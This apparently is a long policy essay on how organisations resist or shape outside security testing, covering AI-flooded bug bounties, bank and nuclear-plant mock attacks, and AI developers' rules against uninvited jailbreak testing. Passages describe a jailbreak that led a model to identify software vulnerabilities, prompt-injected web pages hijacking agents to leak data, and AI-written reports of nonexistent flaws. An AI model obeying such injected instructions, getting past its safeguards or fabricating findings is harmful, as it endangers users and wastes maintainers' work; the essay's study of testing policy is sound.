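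Outsiders can better judge whether an organisation is serious about inviting testers by asking how many confirmed flaws remain unfixed and how old they are. The Internet Bug Bounty partly addressed the problem of unfixed flaws by paying only after a repair and giving maintainers a share. The weakness of this rule was that finders had to wait for other people to fix the flaw before being paid.

### What the law requires

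Several laws now oblige organisations to accept reports of security flaws. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01 covers US federal agencies. Since April 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required makers of internet-connected consumer products, such as Eken's doorbells, to publish a contact for reports and say when the finder can expect an acknowledgement and updates. The act sets no deadline for fixing the flaw.

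The United States has stricter rules for medical devices. Before selling a device that can connect to the internet, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration a plan to find and deal with flaws after the sale, including through coordinated disclosure. The regulator can keep the device off the market, which gives it more power than most authorities have over a website.

The EU's NIS2 directive applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and health. Their security measures must cover how they handle and disclose vulnerabilities, and each member state must name a body that can mediate between companies and the people who find vulnerabilities.

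The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, adds a duty to report flaws to the authorities. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

Like the breach-disclosure duty that Schwarcz and colleagues propose, this one gives companies no reason to avoid testing, because it doesn't apply to flaws that nobody is exploiting.

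These laws leave large gaps. None of them requires an American supermarket chain to offer a way to report a flaw in its website. Open-source volunteers generally have no legal duty to fix anything either, though Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, points out that some of curl's developers sell support to companies and owe those customers secure software. Ignoring a real flaw also won't keep it out of CVE, a public catalogue that numbers flaws, because if a project won't assign a number, the finder can appeal and someone else will.

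### What AI-generated reports did to bounties

Some organisations withdrew or cut back their bounties in 2025 and 2026 because too many people were submitting reports. curl is the best-documented case. Its bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of reports were real, but that fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in plausible AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

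If a report takes $500 of an engineer's time, as in the earlier example, the fall raises the cost of finding one real flaw from about $3,300 to more than $10,000, before any reward. The maintainers tried milder remedies before ending the bounty in January 2026. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, they asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. They also banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and tried public shaming, which helped a little.

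After curl closed its bug bounty, it went on accepting reports without paying for them and wanted to publish them all, so a wish to hide its flaws can't plausibly explain the closure. An organisation can close a bounty because of workload alone.

*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the invented flaws had almost gone by April. About 15% of reports were real again, but reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025, nearly all with the help of AI. Ending the rewards may have put off the worst offenders, but the AI models had also improved, and curl's figures don't show how much each contributed. Money alone doesn't explain the original flood, because HackerOne's data showed no similar rise at other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails.

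Real flaws are harder to deal with than invented ones, because someone has to repair them. In late October the curl project received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The team responded by handling all low- and medium-severity flaws in the open, where anyone can read about them before they are repaired, which an organisation that feared exposure would not have done. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but hoped that more people would help with the work.

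Ten days after that change took effect, a free scanning service that curl had signed up for, run by the AI company Anthropic, sent the team a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) noted in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service itself rated 44 of them as low severity. He thought other people with similar tools would probably have found them anyway.

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on 27 March for much the same reason. HackerOne said AI was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them. The pause also ended rewards at projects that hadn't chosen to stop, including Node.js, which had relied on the fund since 2016, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

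Companies with far more staff cut back too. Bugcrowd told reporters that its submissions more than quadrupled in three weeks of March and that most were worthless. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. On 1 October, Google suspended rewards for flaws in its open-source products until 2027. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google's statement that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. Stenberg was seeing nearly the reverse in the same month. Google was offering up to $31,337 per flaw and curl was offering nothing, so money may still attract people who don't check their work. Google kept its other bounties open, including those for its cloud and AI products.

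GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts other people's code, reserves its highest rewards for invited testers. In July it cut public rewards by at least half, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw now earns a member of the public $10,000, while invited testers can earn $30,000 or more. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, linked the change to poor AI-generated submissions. The change should reduce their number, but it also makes the best-paid testers depend on GitHub's goodwill for their next invitation, so they may be slower to complain in public about an unrepaired flaw.

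Intel's motive is harder to judge. In September it replaced bounties of up to $100,000 with an unpaid disclosure programme, and it gave no reason, according to *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* (Downing, 2026). Outsiders might reasonably guess that Intel was receiving too many reports, but they could make the same guess about an organisation that ended its bounties because it was tired of hearing about its flaws.

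When an organisation stops paying testers for reports, what it still allows them to do is better evidence of its motives than the explanation it gives. If it is short of staff, it should still accept unpaid reports and welcome anything that makes them quicker to check. It doesn't need new clauses requiring testers to stay silent.

AI also makes refusal more dangerous, because criminals can use the same tools. The organisation in the earlier model refused a test when an unrepaired flaw had a 10% chance of being exploited. With the other figures unchanged, it would accept if that chance rose above about 14%. But this assumes it has staff free to repair the flaw, which it may not. At curl, for example, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports.

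## What happens when a regulator orders the test?

An organisation that can't refuse a test can still try to make it easier. Someone has to choose the targets, hire the attackers, set the date and decide who reads the report. Financial supervisors in Britain and the EU tightly control most of these choices. In the United States, the nuclear industry has argued over them since the 1990s, and in April 2026 its regulator agreed to let plants run their own tests.

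### How supervisors test banks

British financial regulators have tested important firms under the CBEST programme since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, firms usually take part because a regulator has asked them to, sometimes after an incident, but they may also volunteer. The process takes nine to twelve months, including about 14 weeks for the attack.

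Suppose the bank with the faulty statement link receives a letter telling it to start a test. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, the regulator names the services to test, such as customers' access to their accounts. The bank proposes a list of the systems those services depend on and explains its choice. The two sides then agree on what the attackers will try to do, such as stealing data or shutting a system down. The bank can't keep customer accounts out of the test, but it might argue that the statement service is too minor to include.

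The bank hires the testers from companies that the Bank of England has accredited. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test. The group usually includes just one expert for each system, and the regulator must approve any new member. The group can pause the attack if a system is in danger.

The guide also requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has kept vulnerable systems out of the scope, warned its defenders, manipulated the final report or pressed the testers for a good result. The regulators evidently expect some firms that can't refuse a test to cheat on it. But the rule relies on testers to report a client that might hire them again.

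The regulator can ask for drafts as well as final reports, which makes it harder for the bank's lawyers to hide a terrible assessment by never finalising it. Before the bank sends a report, it removes some details, such as system names and internet addresses, so that a leak from the regulator would be less useful to criminals. The regulator then supervises the repairs.

The EU's compulsory tests work in much the same way, but they give the bank more choice. The European Commission's regulation takes its method from TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework for such tests. The bank selects the functions to attack, whereas in Britain the regulator would name them. It also picks at least three attack scenarios from those that an outside intelligence firm proposes. Some firms may use their own employees as testers if the authority agrees, but every third test must use outside testers.

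Other parts of the regulation make the test harder to pass. Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network. Without one, they might spend all twelve weeks on a strong outer defence and never reach the weak systems behind it.

The regulation encourages authorities to keep the officials who manage a test from supervising the same bank during the test. This might make the bank less afraid of what the testers find, although those officials later work with the bank's supervisors on the findings and the repair plan.

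### What the tests of banks find

The Bank of England's latest review of CBEST results, *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), covers 13 assessments in which 469 attack tactics succeeded, an average of 36 per firm. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, and some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Firms left systems unpatched and tuned their alarms so poorly that the alarms missed the early stages of an attack.

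The same firms scored their own threat intelligence work above target in every category. A firm can study attackers well and still fail to keep them out, so these scores are consistent with the testers' findings. But a supervisor who saw only the self-assessments would have had a much more favourable view of the firms' security.

The findings have been similar for years. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* said its results "again" showed the importance of basic precautions, and American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the 2025 review as saying that its results "continue to highlight gaps". The reviews combine the results of all the firms tested in a period and don't follow any one firm from test to test, so they can't show whether a firm made its repairs or ignored its report.

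The regulators do seem worried about repairs. They warn that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, and want firms to check that their fixes work. They also strongly encourage firms to change testers between tests, and say they will question firms that don't. Their stated reason is that different testers use different methods. Rotation may also make testers more candid, since a company that doesn't expect to do the next test has less reason to please the client.

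The public learns very little from these tests. Before 2023, only the participating firms received the CBEST findings, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). Anyone can now read the yearly review, but it doesn't name the firms, so customers still can't find out how their own banks did. American Banker reports that US regulators focus on tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack. Such an exercise would probably miss the faulty statement link, because nobody touches the system.

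### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, requires each plant to be able to defeat an assumed attack. It specifies the attackers' number, training and weapons, and keeps the details from the public. From 1991 to 2001 it tested plants with mock attacks, in which the attackers tried to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment that a real attack would have melted the reactor core.

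By 1998 they had beaten security at 27 of the 57 plants tested, or 47%, according to Lyman (2026), *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear security, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) took the same percentage from an internal NRC memo. In March 1998, inspectors at the Vermont Yankee plant managed to climb the fences at six of ten places, and one got a fake pistol past a security check in a backpack.

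The NRC stopped the mock attacks at the end of September 1998. One of its officials cited a shrinking budget and a debate about whether the agency had the legal authority to run them. The budget was a weak reason, since the programme employed three people and cost $90,000 a year. Plants spent between $140,000 and $800,000 preparing for one exercise, and some had complained. Three of the NRC's security specialists accused the agency of putting the industry's profits ahead of public safety.

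The legal argument was stronger, because no law, regulation or order required the exercises. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, confirmed this in *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003). Every plant had still agreed to take part, presumably because the agency that asked also controlled its licence.

*Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View*, written by Gillespie, Ten Eyck and Beach for the NRC in 1998, found a related problem. Most plants complied with their NRC-approved security plans but couldn't necessarily show that they could stop the assumed attack. Inspectors could take action against a plant only for breaking its plan, so a plant could lose a mock attack without breaking any enforceable rule. Making it hire more guards might then amount to imposing a new requirement without the proper procedure. The panel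 advised the NRC to stop the exercises until it had sorted out its rules. This would have been fairer to the plants but would also have removed the test that revealed the problem.

The decision lasted less than six weeks. Eleven inspection officials had objected in writing, and the Los Angeles Times published its story on 3 November. The next day the NRC (1998) called such reports misleading. On 10 November, its chairman ordered the staff to reinstate the programme immediately and test the remaining 11 plants.

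Some security managers in the industry valued the tests. The manager at the San Onofre plant in California called the programme "excellent" and said his company had never complained about the cost. He compared the plant's own drills to practice sessions and the NRC's exercise to "the big game". Other security managers admitted to David Orrik, who ran the programme, that they couldn't justify some of their spending without the prospect of another visit. A test that a company would rather avoid can therefore help a manager get money for repairs.

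### How the plants improved their chances

The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice because a plant needed a second team of guards to protect it from real attackers during the exercise. But plants also used the time to add guards, fences and defensive positions.

GAO studied the reports of 80 exercises. In 45 of them, the plant had strengthened its defences or given its guards extra training, and it lost at least one mock attack in ten of these exercises (22%). In the other 35, the plant relied on its ordinary defences, and it lost at least one mock attack in 19 (54%). The real difference may have been larger, because the reports left out many of the extra guards. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 exercises, the plant had used more guards than its security plan required, 80% more on average.

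The plant could then go back to ten guards, because the NRC could hold it only to its plan, which didn't include the extra guards. A pass therefore showed that the plant could defend itself when it knew the date of the attack, but gave little evidence of whether it could do so on an ordinary night. In November 2000 the NRC stopped allowing extra guards and barriers, but it held only eight more exercises before suspending the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

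The NRC also made the test easier by leaving out some of the abilities it assumed real attackers would have. The official in charge told GAO that including them would have led to too many defeats, and that this might have ended the programme. That fear was reasonable after 1998. A regulator whose test embarrasses a whole industry may have to weaken the test to keep it.

Other weaknesses had less to do with politics. The attackers were mostly off-duty guards and plant managers with no training in attacking, and some had an interest in losing. (Lyman remembers the NRC supplying the attackers, with help from former special forces, but GAO based its account on the exercise reports.) Most attackers carried rubber guns, and in one exercise the judges couldn't tell when anyone had fired. The NRC took 98 days on average to issue a report and then allowed another 51 days for permanent repairs. A plant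 could therefore take nearly five months to fix a weakness, though it had to put temporary protection in place for severe ones. The NRC replied that these issues were relatively minor and that GAO had ignored improvements made since September 2001.

GAO pointed to the Department of Energy, which guards nuclear weapons sites, as an example of better practice. The department trained its attackers to think like terrorists, gave them laser weapons that registered hits, and had them carry out the full assumed attack. If a site added guards for an exercise, it had to keep them afterwards.

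Even these terms didn't prevent cheating. In the summer of 2003, guards at the department's Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee defeated four mock attacks. They did so well that the department's inspector general investigated and found that at least two guards had seen computer simulations of the attacks a day earlier. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Guards at nuclear weapons plant were warned of terror exercise*, the inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable". In *Nuclear Power Plants*, the follow-up to its 2003 report, GAO noted that a leak of the planned scenario might also have helped the guards in one of the three power plant exercises it watched.

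Banks can avoid this problem more easily because their engineers can safely mistake a test for a real attack, whereas guards with loaded guns have to know that an exercise is taking place.

### The attackers' employer

The NRC restarted full exercises in November 2004 with better-trained attackers, but it let the industry supply them. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, hired Wackenhut, which already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. POGO, a watchdog group, had expected the NRC to build its own team and called the arrangement a "blatant conflict of interest".

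Wackenhut's attackers would regularly face guards who worked for the same company. If they won, they would embarrass their employer and perhaps cost it a contract. At plants that a competitor guarded, Wackenhut would have had an incentive to win.

The NRC accepted that people might see a conflict of interest. It argued that the old mix of attackers had been inconsistent, and that Wackenhut knew how plant security worked. It also said that guards would not take part in attacks on their own plant, that the team would train to NRC standards, and that inspectors would judge the attackers' performance at every exercise. These rules addressed individual guards' loyalty to their own plants, but did less about the interests of the company that managed them. The NRC's inspector general later examined how the agency had handled the matter, including a proposal from the Department of Energy to provide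 attackers instead.

Congress settled part of the dispute in 2005 by requiring the NRC to run exercises every three years. The industry kept its role in providing the attackers. According to a 2026 NRC staff paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute manages one team, and Entergy and NextEra, two companies that own nuclear plants, manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both teams.

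### Plants take over their own tests

After the dispute in 1998, the Nuclear Energy Institute first suggested that plants should run their own exercises, with the NRC only observing. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman believes the NRC was about to accept the idea when the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically impossible.

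The institute tried again in March 2025, when it asked the NRC to let plants write the scenarios, subject to the NRC's approval. By July it wanted the NRC to stop running exercises altogether. An executive order had meanwhile directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry.

The commissioners agreed to most of this in April 2026. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), plants now get a larger part in writing scenarios. After the current round of inspections ends in 2028, each plant will run its own exercise while the NRC watches. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and its staff proposed spending 40 to 50% less time inspecting them.

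The best reason for concern is that the exercises plants run for themselves lack three protections against conflicts of interest that the NRC's exercises have, according to the NRC's own staff paper: attackers independent of the plant, standard laser equipment, and scenarios written by the NRC. The commissioners decided to give up the NRC's equipment and attackers before they told staff to look for unintended consequences.

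### Five terms that decide what a test can find

Orders and strong requests get tests done, but organisations still have plenty of room to resist the terms. The table compares five of these terms, which any law requiring AI audits would also have to settle.

| | UK finance (CBEST) | EU finance | US nuclear plants, 1991–2001 | US nuclear plants, 2004–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows in advance | A small control group | A small control team and the management body | The whole plant, up to 12 months ahead | The whole plant, about six weeks ahead |
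| Who sets the scope | Regulator names services, firm proposes systems | Firm proposes, authority approves | NRC, using less than the full assumed attack | NRC, after touring the plant |
| Who attacks | An accredited company that the firm hires | A company that the firm hires, or sometimes its own staff | Mostly off-duty guards and managers | An industry team without the plant's own guards |
| What the public sees | A yearly review without names | Nothing that the rules require | The failure rate, after NRC staff protested | A yearly report without plant names |
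| What happens to weaknesses | Regulator supervises repairs | Firm plans a repair for every finding | Plant repairs them but may drop extra guards | Plant records and corrects them, and NRC rates how serious a defeat is |

The six weeks' notice comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #151* (2013), which accepts that some notice is necessary.

A strict term in a test can make up for a lax one. A bank chooses its own testers, which could be a serious weakness, but its defenders don't know about the attack and the supervisor can read the drafts. At nuclear plants in the 1990s, a critical regulator ran the exercise, but everyone had prepared for it. A test is most worrying when the organisation controls several of the terms at once, as nuclear plants will from 2028.

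Secrecy also affects how much resistance outsiders can see. The public knows about the nuclear industry's campaign because NRC staff leaked their objections, and because the industry's letters to a public agency are on record. Banks may resist their tests less, since a confidential finding loses them fewer customers. Or they may argue with supervisors just as hard, but in private. The British regulators' rules against manipulation show that they take this possibility seriously.

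### The case for easier terms

The tested organisations have reasonable arguments about safety, cost and realism. The European Commission's regulation warns that an attack on live systems can crash them or expose data, and it lets the control team suspend a test when either seems likely. It also requires testers to carry insurance and to remove their tools afterwards. These protections reduce the danger while still keeping the test secret from the defenders and including the most important systems.

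The cost of the nuclear exercises was modest. Even the highest figure, $800,000, comes to $100,000 a year over the eight years that usually passed between exercises in the 1990s. At one exercise every three years, it would be about $270,000 a year before inflation. A plant that loses presumably spends more on the permanent guards and barriers it then needs, but it would need those to meet the NRC's requirement even if no one tested it.

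The most interesting argument for involving plants is realism. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that plants "know their facilities better than we do", so their help will make the attacks more realistic. The Department of Energy already lets a team at each site develop scenarios, which a federal official must approve. The attack the NRC assumes may also include an insider, who would know the building well.

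But this knowledge makes an exercise more realistic only if the attackers have it and the defenders don't know how the attackers will use it. The NRC could collect the information and still write the scenario. Under its current procedure, inspectors spend a week at the plant preparing, and the plant then has two weeks to challenge anything it considers unrealistic.

Groom also argued that the old labels made both sides care too much about winning. The EU's bank tests have no pass mark either, which supports the idea that people can learn more from a test that isn't scored. The bank must still give the authority a repair plan.

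### Did repeated testing improve defences?

Nuclear plants have become much better at defeating mock attacks. Lyman, who has no reason to favor the industry, says that 5 to 10% now fail each year, compared with 47% in the 1990s. The attacks also became harder over that period, with larger and better-trained attacking forces.

Part of the fall in the failure rate comes from running fewer attacks per inspection. San Onofre's manager said the NRC might run five or six scenarios against a plant in the 1990s, and a plant failed if it lost any of them. If each plant faced five attacks and had the same chance of losing each one, a 47% failure rate means plants lost about 12% of the attacks. The NRC later cut its exercises from three per inspection to two, and now runs one. With two attacks per inspection, a failure rate of 5 to 10% means plants lost about 3 to 5%. On these rough assumptions, the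 improvement is still large, though smaller than the fall in the published rates.

Testing doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the NRC also ordered plants to strengthen their guard forces and barriers after September 2001. But mock attacks still reveal problems that inspectors can't find in documents. The NRC's staff paper reports that some plants continue to fail despite several earlier exercises, and that watching the guards move led to advice on how they could avoid shooting one another.

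A failure rate also depends heavily on the kind of test. When the NRC published its results for 2014, Power Magazine compared them with a report that US airport screeners had missed mock explosives or banned weapons in 95% of checkpoint tests. Nuclear guards looked far better, but the magazine noted that the tests used different methods. Guards can stop an attacker at several points on the way to the reactor, and they know an attack is coming. A screener may get only one chance to find a hidden object.

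The change in 2028 will make it harder to tell whether nuclear security is getting worse. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if they see a significant decline, but plants will be running the exercises themselves, and the NRC will no longer record which ones they lose.

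## Do AI developers treat uninvited testers as software companies did?

AI developers treat people who report an ordinary security flaw, such as a way into another customer's account, much as software companies now do. They publish an address for reports, pay rewards and promise not to sue. They are stricter with uninvited testers who test the behaviour of the AI model itself, for example by trying to make it help with a cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid such testing without permission, and a tester who does it anyway can lose her account.

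### Four expectations

If AI companies and their customers behave like the banks, software makers and nuclear plants that faced testers before them, four things should happen:

1. Developers will restrain uninvited testers mainly through contract terms and account bans. Security researchers already name contract law as a risk more often than any other kind, and a company can close an account without going to court.
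2. Developers will invite testing where they control what testers may look at and what they may publish, as most companies with bug bounties do.
3. Developers will accept compulsory audits more readily if the auditors check whether a company has kept its own commitments. Most American nuclear plants complied with their own approved security plans, while their industry campaigned to take over the mock attacks.
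4. Deployers will do the minimum where enforcement is weak. Lawyers for companies that had suffered breaches took requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission much more seriously than requests from the Federal Trade Commission.

The first expectation would be wrong if developers mostly sued testers, or if they gave strangers written permission to test and took no action against their accounts.

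### How AI models differ from other software

AI models differ from other software in ways that could make these expectations wrong. Several of these differences mattered in a dispute over Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities for them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials on 11 June, and that at least five other companies called them that evening or the next morning. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until the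 government lifted the order on 30 June.

The flaw was hard to repair without affecting legitimate users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The bank in the earlier examples could repair its statement link without inconveniencing anyone, whereas an AI developer often has to choose between leaving a gap and annoying its customers. Anthropic also thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

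This should make developers more reluctant to be tested. The organisation in the earlier example would refuse a test if its cost of knowing exceeded about $1.17m. If the repair only halved the chance of an attack, that threshold would fall to about $0.17m.

People also disagreed about whether Amazon had found a flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the work was routine for people defending their own systems. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and shown a "lack of seriousness". There could be no similar dispute about the bank's link, because customers are plainly not supposed to read other customers' statements.

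Such disputes push developers towards resistance because they make unwelcome reports easier to dismiss and give developers reason to fear that outsiders will make too much of minor ones. Promising less may not help. Anthropic pointed out in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would get through, and the government had acted anyway.

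Anthropic has since worked with Amazon and other partners to draft a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could learn of it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero whatever its other features, so Amazon's finding would presumably score zero if Anthropic's account of it is right. A shared scale could shorten these arguments, but developers are helping to write the test for flaws in their own products. The draft does at least let raters raise a calculated score but not lower it.

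Publishing a jailbreak can help attackers, since anyone with an account may be able to try it the same day. Software companies make the same complaint about published flaws, and the usual answer is that the finder should wait for the repair before publishing. If a jailbreak is never completely repaired, that could mean never publishing. This gives AI developers a stronger case for controlling publication than most software companies have, but it doesn't justify preventing the testing itself.

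AI developers also have more control over access. Volkswagen couldn't stop researchers from buying a locksmith's tool and studying the software that came with it. The best-known AI models mostly run on the developer's own computers, and people need an account to use them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders can see many posts on social media but can't see what a model tells other users. A developer that can end a research project by closing an account has little need to sue, which supports the first expectation.

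*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this dependence matters in twelve African projects that evaluated AI. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power or access to models were at most partly independent. That result follows partly from the paper's definitions, which count evaluators as independent only if they can run adversarial tests without risking their access.

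Models that people can download are an exception. Longpre and colleagues found that much independent testing used Meta's Llama 2, because researchers could run it on their own machines and Meta couldn't close their accounts. (Meta kept some control through the licence, which ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.)

Finally, a ban does more harm to AI researchers than to testers of online shops, because only a few companies have leading models. A tester banned by one shop can study another, but a researcher banned by OpenAI loses one of a handful of models worth studying, and perhaps a tool she needs for other work. Having so few companies could also make reform easier, since promises from a handful of them would protect most of the research that matters.

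### Terms and bans in 2024

Early in 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues compared the rules of seven AI companies. The terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the work that independent testers were already publishing, including jailbreaks. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing", but several of the same researchers noted in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Cohere made no explicit legal promise.

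The group knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist, one of the 23, who was showing that its images copied existing work, and gave no warning or reason. Midjourney didn't refund suspended accounts, so a researcher could lose hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open another account. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

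Lawsuits against testers played a much smaller part. The closest example in Longpre and colleagues' account is OpenAI's response when the *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

A ban has two advantages for a developer over a lawyer's letter, since it costs almost nothing and is less likely to make the news. But unlike the English court order against the researchers Volkswagen sued, a ban can't stop a tester from publishing what she has already found.

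These accounts don't show how common bans were. They came from the group's own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, and the group withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity. Its members also had an interest in easier access, but they acknowledged that they could not hear from people who had been too worried to start testing. Developers used the power their terms gave them only some of the time. The group reported that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and it cited dozens of published studies that had found flaws in released models.

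Because researchers were unsure when a company would use that power, many waited to see what others got away with and then copied them. Some chose to study milder problems or shared their findings only with close contacts.

### The proposal for two safe harbours

Several of the companies already had safe harbours in 2024, but these covered only traditional security flaws. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

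Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises that would cover all kinds of flaws in a model's behaviour. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that forbade their work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

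An open letter in March 2024 made the same request and was signed by more than 350 people, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). By then, OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the researchers thought the safe harbour's scope was still unclear.

Stanford HAI's February 2025 brief said that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Six of the letter's organisers wrote the brief, and it relied on their 2024 review of the seven companies, so it is weak evidence of what companies had done since that review. It also noted that many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

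### The 2024 copyright ruling

Researchers also asked the US government for a new exemption from Section 1201, the copyright provision against breaking digital locks. The exemption would have covered research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, including tests for bias and other harmful outputs.

In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to grant the researchers an exemption from Section 1201, but the reasons for the refusal helped them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Copyright Office, which advised the Librarian, did not think Section 1201 applied to several common practices: using prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and exceeding limits on how fast a user may send requests. It therefore concluded that researchers didn't need an exemption for these. The center presents this as a success for the Hacking Policy Council, which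 had asked for the clarification, so it may overstate the benefit. It also warns that Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may apply as well.

The ruling gives researchers a good reply to threats under Section 1201, but it doesn't affect AI developers' terms of service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids bypassing its models' safeguards "without prior authorization from Anthropic" and opening a new account after a ban. The government has therefore weakened a legal threat that AI developers seem to have rarely used, but developers can still ban researchers' accounts.

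### What the rules say now

OpenAI's current rules are, if anything, blunter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as weapons development and attempts to infringe intellectual property. The policies don't define safety testing. They allow research and "model evaluation and benchmarking", so measuring how well a model answers medical questions is probably fine, but trying to make it give dangerous answers probably isn't. A university researcher would have trouble telling whether the 2024 promise still protected her.

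Testers who lose their accounts have some recourse. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let users appeal if they think the company has suspended them by mistake. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to its usage policies, but it chooses the partner and sets the conditions.

Under its policy, Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation with steps ranging from a warning to closing the account. It also asks users to report harmful outputs they come across, and it doesn't treat triggering an automatic block as proof by itself that someone has broken the rules. The policy therefore leaves room for accidental discoveries of harmful outputs, as UnitedHealth's does for flaws in its website, but gives no general permission to search for them.

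OpenAI and Anthropic both run public bug bounties, and the rules separate security flaws from jailbreaks. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic's bounty rules, which HackerOne published in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks and harmful content, though people may email these to a separate address. Anthropic decides in its "sole determination" whether a tester acted in good faith, much as it did in 2024. Testers may not tell anyone about a flaw until they have written confirmation from the company, and the rules set no deadline for giving it. Testers may, however, report similar flaws to other companies.

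Some bounties now pay for safety flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for problems that aren't conventional security vulnerabilities. For example, it covers hidden instructions on a web page that take control of a user's AI agent and make it leak their data, if the attack works at least half the time. The programme goes further than most software bounties, but it excludes jailbreaks.

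OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks privately. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards into a permanent one and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply, and those it accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to defend when the subject is biological weapons, but the agreement can also hide how long a flaw went unfixed, and outsiders can't tell how OpenAI chooses among applicants.

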